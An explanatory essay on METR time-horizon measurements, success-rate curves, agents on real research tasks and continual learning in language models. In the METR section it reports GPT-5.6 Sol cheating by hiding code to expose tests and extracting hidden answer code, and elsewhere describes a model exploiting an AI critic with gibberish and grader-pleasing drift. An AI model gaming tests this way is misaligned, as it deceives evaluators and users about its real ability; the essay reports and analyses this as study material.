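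To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The best models now complete some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results place only a weak upper limit on their estimated horizons. The human times are also least well supported for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

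Opus 4.6 already had this problem, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon was three hours, so the horizon could have doubled anywhere from less than once to more than four times in half a year. METR's David Rein wrote of the estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally either. Still, the models were clearly improving fast, though nobody knew the exact rate. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she had predicted the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

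### What if the model cheats?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate of the task length a model can complete can change without any change in the model's behaviour. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

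METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated gave 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

Although attempts in which the model cheated don't show whether it could have done the task honestly, dropping them could make the model look better than it is, because models may cheat most where the honest route is hardest. Someone who wants the work done would count cheating as a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures. It still isn't a good measure of ability. METR considers none of the three robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals.

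### How much depends on the human times?

Even without cheating, the accuracy of a horizon depends on the accuracy of the human times used to calculate it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours.

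That makes sense, because an error that stretches all the human times equally doesn't affect how fast the horizon grows, though an error that grows with task length would. For example, METR may have given the longest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

METR's time horizons have known biases in both directions. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, since the people it pays lack the context that professionals have in their daily work. Witkin objects more generally, in *Against the METR graph*, that the human sample is small and biased.

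The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven scale for difficulty, so a steady doubling time doesn't have to mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

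### From half the time to nearly every time

Few people would give a task to a system that fails half the time, unless the result is easy to check. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. These horizons have to be estimated by modelling how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The simplest such model comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however long the task. This is the compounding formula for puzzle moves with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

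P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

The 50% horizon H then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A task twice as long succeeds 25% of the time, and one three times as long 12.5% of the time. The other horizons are fixed fractions of H:

80% horizon = H × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 H

99% horizon = H × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ H/70

Mythos Preview's measured ratio is lower than Ord's. Its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is 0.19 of its 50% horizon of 16 hours, and since 16 hours is a lower bound, the true ratio could be even smaller. This model alone is weak evidence, because a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, which is within METR's interval, would fit Ord's ratio exactly. But other models' ratios are also below Ord's. METR's figures for GPT-4 were about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%, a ratio of roughly 0.15. Its first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 0.07. METR reads both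 horizons off the same fitted curve, so these ratios are only a rough check and can't replace fitting the two statistical models to the raw results.

Gus Hamilton did fit the raw results, and his analysis changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepts that the hazard isn't constant. Hamilton used a Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, k:

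P(success) = 2^(−(t/H)ᵏ)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, usually close to 0.6, while people had about 0.37. The improvement over the years came from longer horizons, and k changed little. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to the measured ratios.

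The table shows what these values imply for a model and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | AI models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

AI models do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and better on long ones. In this comparison, people fail more often than AI models on the short tasks but succeed much more often on the long ones.

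The data record only whether each task succeeded, not when an attempt went wrong. They therefore can't show that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, for example because it has settled on a plan that works. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. If a model fails some tasks at every length and succeeds at others even when they are long, its overall success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 got a third of the tasks right every time and a third wrong every time, which suggests that this mixture explains a good part of the curve.

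How long a task models can complete with high reliability remains very uncertain. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, predicts 99% horizons twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he admits that the data aren't enough to choose between them.

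### Success on real research tasks

METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and possible to score automatically. Witkin points out that they also involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges all this, and its own studies found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

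OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at its real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

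Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice. It puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. It calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

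Those multiples compare real work with an extrapolation, since METR has never measured an 80% horizon of six hours or more. Against the 3 hours 6 minutes METR measured for Mythos Preview, the gaps are about 21-fold and 12-fold. Part of each gap must come from differences in who set the human times. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers in METR's sample. Even so, the comparison probably understates the gaps, because companies were probably using newer models by the autumn.

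Naam also argues that the horizon for real work is growing far more slowly than the forecasts, judging by OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October. How fast it grows depends partly on the curve. Treating OpenAI's two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), one can draw either kind of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Curve and month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
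|---|---|---|
| Logistic, March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Logistic, October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, March | 35 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, October | 2 hours 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

On both curves, the 50% horizon was a little over two hours in October. Over seven months, the 80% horizon grew by about 30% on the logistic curve but increased threefold on the Weibull. Only results on much shorter tasks can show which curve is more accurate. Both put the 80% horizon at minutes, so Naam's point about the present level seems sound, even if the point about growth is less secure.

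### How long runs go wrong

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how models can fail at a long task even when each part of it is easy. A model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee over a very long series of actions. Some runs made money. Others failed after the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and a few ended in long digressions unrelated to the business. Models rarely recovered from these breakdowns. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

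Conversations can fail in a similar way after only a few turns. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. The models did much worse when the instructions came in pieces. They often guessed at the missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept to it when later messages contradicted the guess. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the requirements in the first message.

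Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well recover more often. But newer models can also drift from what the user wanted. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), a late-November review of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that mission creep is common and that the model is very good at satisfying an automatic grader, whose criteria may not match the user's intent. This is one reviewer's judgement, though it fits what METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol.

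The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is striking by comparison, but a mathematician guided the work and a program could reject any faulty step. An agent running a business has neither kind of help. The proof also has no time horizon in METR's sense, because nobody has timed a person on the same task.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has since tried to extend its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still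 improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but the bar must be fairly low if a design can reach it without being useful.

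One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Performance is also harder to measure on tasks without a clear test of success, because people must judge every attempt. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

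## Can a model keep thinking and learning without a fixed end?

A person who works on a question for years gets better at it, and sometimes has a useful idea while doing something else. An ordinary language model can't do this, for three reasons. Its context window is finite, so the start of a long enough line of thought no longer fits. Its weights don't change during use. And the network runs only when a program calls it, so it does nothing between requests.

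Software can save a model's conclusions as text and show them to it again later. One way to test whether the model has also learned them is to remove that text and check whether it handles new cases better than it did before reaching those conclusions. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher compares the context window to working memory and calls what the weights hold a "hazy recollection" of the training text. A model asked about a book often gets it roughly right from its weights, but does much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window.

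### A loop for daydreaming

The essayist Gwern proposes a way to keep a model thinking between requests in *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay from 2025. The idea comes loosely from the human brain, which stays active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. It has four steps:

1. Software picks two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a research question.
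3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Software adds the results that score well to the store, where later rounds can combine them with everything else.

The loop is hard to exhaust because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A store of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, and the next idea kept adds 1,000 more.

Almost all of these pairs yield nothing useful, so the process would be expensive. Gwern guesses from the human example that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects companies to run the loop mainly to produce training data for cheaper models.

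The critic may be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose one pair in 10,000 yields a valuable idea, and the critic accepts 90% of the valuable ideas but also 1% of the worthless ones. The system would then store about 110 worthless ideas for every valuable one and draw on them in later rounds. Gwern's proposal relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make. But Gwern also calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether someone else should review results before the system saves them.

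In an example from Karpathy, researchers trained a model on mathematics with another language model as the critic, and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the critic rated as correct. Gwern's loop would exploit the critic's errors less if nobody trained the first model on the critic's scores, but a search through millions of pairs would still turn up ideas that the critic overrates.

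The essay begins by observing that language models had not yet produced a breakthrough. That observation is out of date since the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. But the proof answered a famous question, while the loop is meant to find connections that nobody would think to ask about.

### Thinking over a book

Karpathy describes a more focused kind of reflection that people do when they read a book. A model training on the book learns to predict each next token, whereas a person treats the book as a set of prompts and learns by working with the material, comparing it with what they already know and perhaps discussing it with friends. He also thinks sleep moves some of the day's events into lasting memory, and that language models have no equivalent stage.

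The obvious remedy is to train the model on its own reflections on the book, but Karpathy expects a model that keeps doing this to get much worse, because its reflections are too alike. Each one looks reasonable by itself, but ten on the same chapter are nearly the same. He says that ChatGPT, similarly, tells only about three jokes.

Chance alone can make the narrowing worse. If a model takes a particular view of a chapter 5% of the time, a set of 20 reflections will leave that view out about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and training on that set will make the view rarer. Karpathy thinks that people's thinking also narrows with age, and that talking to others helps to prevent it. He suspects that rewarding a model for variety would make it drift into rare words or a language of its own. He hasn't tested these ideas, so this is an expert's opinion, but it fits with Cheng and colleagues' finding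 that a model used fewer methods per question after reinforcement learning.

### Preparing before the question arrives

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a modest form of background thinking in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split mathematics problems into a background and a question. The model first received only the background and wrote notes on whatever might be useful later. It then received these notes with the question.

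In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. A model could work out in advance that the second player wins when dividing the stack size by five leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. Once it received the question, it would only have to count those sizes, of which there are 809.

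With such preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school problems and 18% on AIME problems. For a single question, preparation mostly moves the work earlier. When ten questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated beforehand.

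Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. On school problems, models with a large budget for answering did slightly better without preparation. Lin and colleagues suggest the notes contained distracting material. The models' weights never changed and they prepared for only one round, so the results can't show what would remain in the notes after many rounds of additions and rewriting.

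### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, came closer to the kind of reading Karpathy describes. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers use reinforcement learning to favour implications that lead to correct answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after different kinds of training.

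| Trained on | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage taught the model almost nothing, which supports Karpathy's view of reading. SEAL improved by training on its own text, without the decline he predicts. But unlike free reflection, SEAL started from outside passages, and it used questions with known answers to determine which implications to reinforce. It also went through only two rounds of reinforcement learning.

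When the passages arrived one at a time, with an update after each, accuracy on the earlier ones fell gradually but didn't collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the weights held before. *STABLE* (2025) proposes testing each of SEAL's updates before accepting it, and rejecting or shrinking those that would cause too much forgetting.

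### What survives twenty updates?

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They later asked the model whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to say that the vessel would melt, not merely repeat the fact.

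In one version, the model trained on a single statement of each fact in two formats. In another, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After all twenty updates, it correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts when trained on single statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

The researchers then wrote one fact into the model, followed by ten others, and varied the training for each part separately. The table shows the final accuracy on the first fact.

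| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether a model remembered a fact therefore depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. Some forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but typically kept 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability that training had produced.

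*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss over four updates, with recall of the first task falling from 50.9% to 33.5%, 19.9% and then 15.7%. Each update also used up a constant share of the remaining capacity, so about 90% of the capacity would be gone after twelve updates. The requirement that the method leave the model's stored file unchanged may have caused part of the loss, but the study didn't run the same sequence without it.

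Repeated updates can also make a model worse at learning. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) attribute both this problem and forgetting to the way learning from one token changes the model's predictions for others. These changes may damage earlier knowledge sharply in one place or gradually. Over many updates, they also weaken the signals the model needs for further learning.

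Forgetting isn't inevitable, though. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models further on web text published after their original training data ended. Five of them also became more accurate on questions about earlier events, probably because new web pages overlap with old ones and so refreshed older knowledge. A system that learned only from its own recent work would lack that overlap unless it deliberately revisited old material.

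### Are notes enough?

Keeping knowledge as text avoids most of these problems. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, although the grading was more lenient than for the 46% result. People can read a note, correct it or delete it, and a new note doesn't overwrite the old ones. Better handling of its earlier text alone also raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses this approach in a test where agents save memories and skills outside the weights and must pass each level before moving to the next.

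In a stronger version of the case, Patel suggests to Karpathy that a model might learn by itself to keep the notes it needs if training rewarded it for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy isn't convinced, because a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same point.

Keeping notes doesn't always help a model learn. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons between attempts at a complex board game, but hadn't improved after 30 attempts. The models may have written poor notes, but skill at a game is also hard to put into words. With a large collection of notes, the system also has to find the right one before the model has identified a need for it.

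Gwern adds that no one with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories, is known to have produced a major new idea. The comparison to language models is weaker than it sounds, because a model can read a thousand pages of its own notes far faster than a person can.

The answer may depend on what has to be learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that change the prompt, compress the context or train the weights. Distillation (training on a model's outputs) accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use replaced them best but was vulnerable to errors in the reward. A changed address is probably best kept as a note, while a way of working that applies to every task may be worth training into the weights. Karpathy imagines something similar for personal assistants, with a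 very long context and a small set of extra weights for each user.

### Six days on an open research question

A model with better memory would still need to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues tested this judgement by giving agents the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own tokens and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

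They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The second rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that the detector it was looking for couldn't exist.

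Another copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts, much like the critic in Gwern's loop, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether this critic would have recognised a good one.

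Poor memory explains some of the failures. The agents acknowledged rules about page length and time for exploration, then ignored them, and Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions were lost when the software compacted the context. Poor memory doesn't explain why both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, since they could check the balance at any time.

The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found better data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced a weak negative result.

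Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had written the original papers, knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged the negative results. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and more time might not have fixed those problems.

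Even here, people chose the questions and set a deadline. Without a deadline, an agent would also have to judge when its work was finished. One of these agents declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
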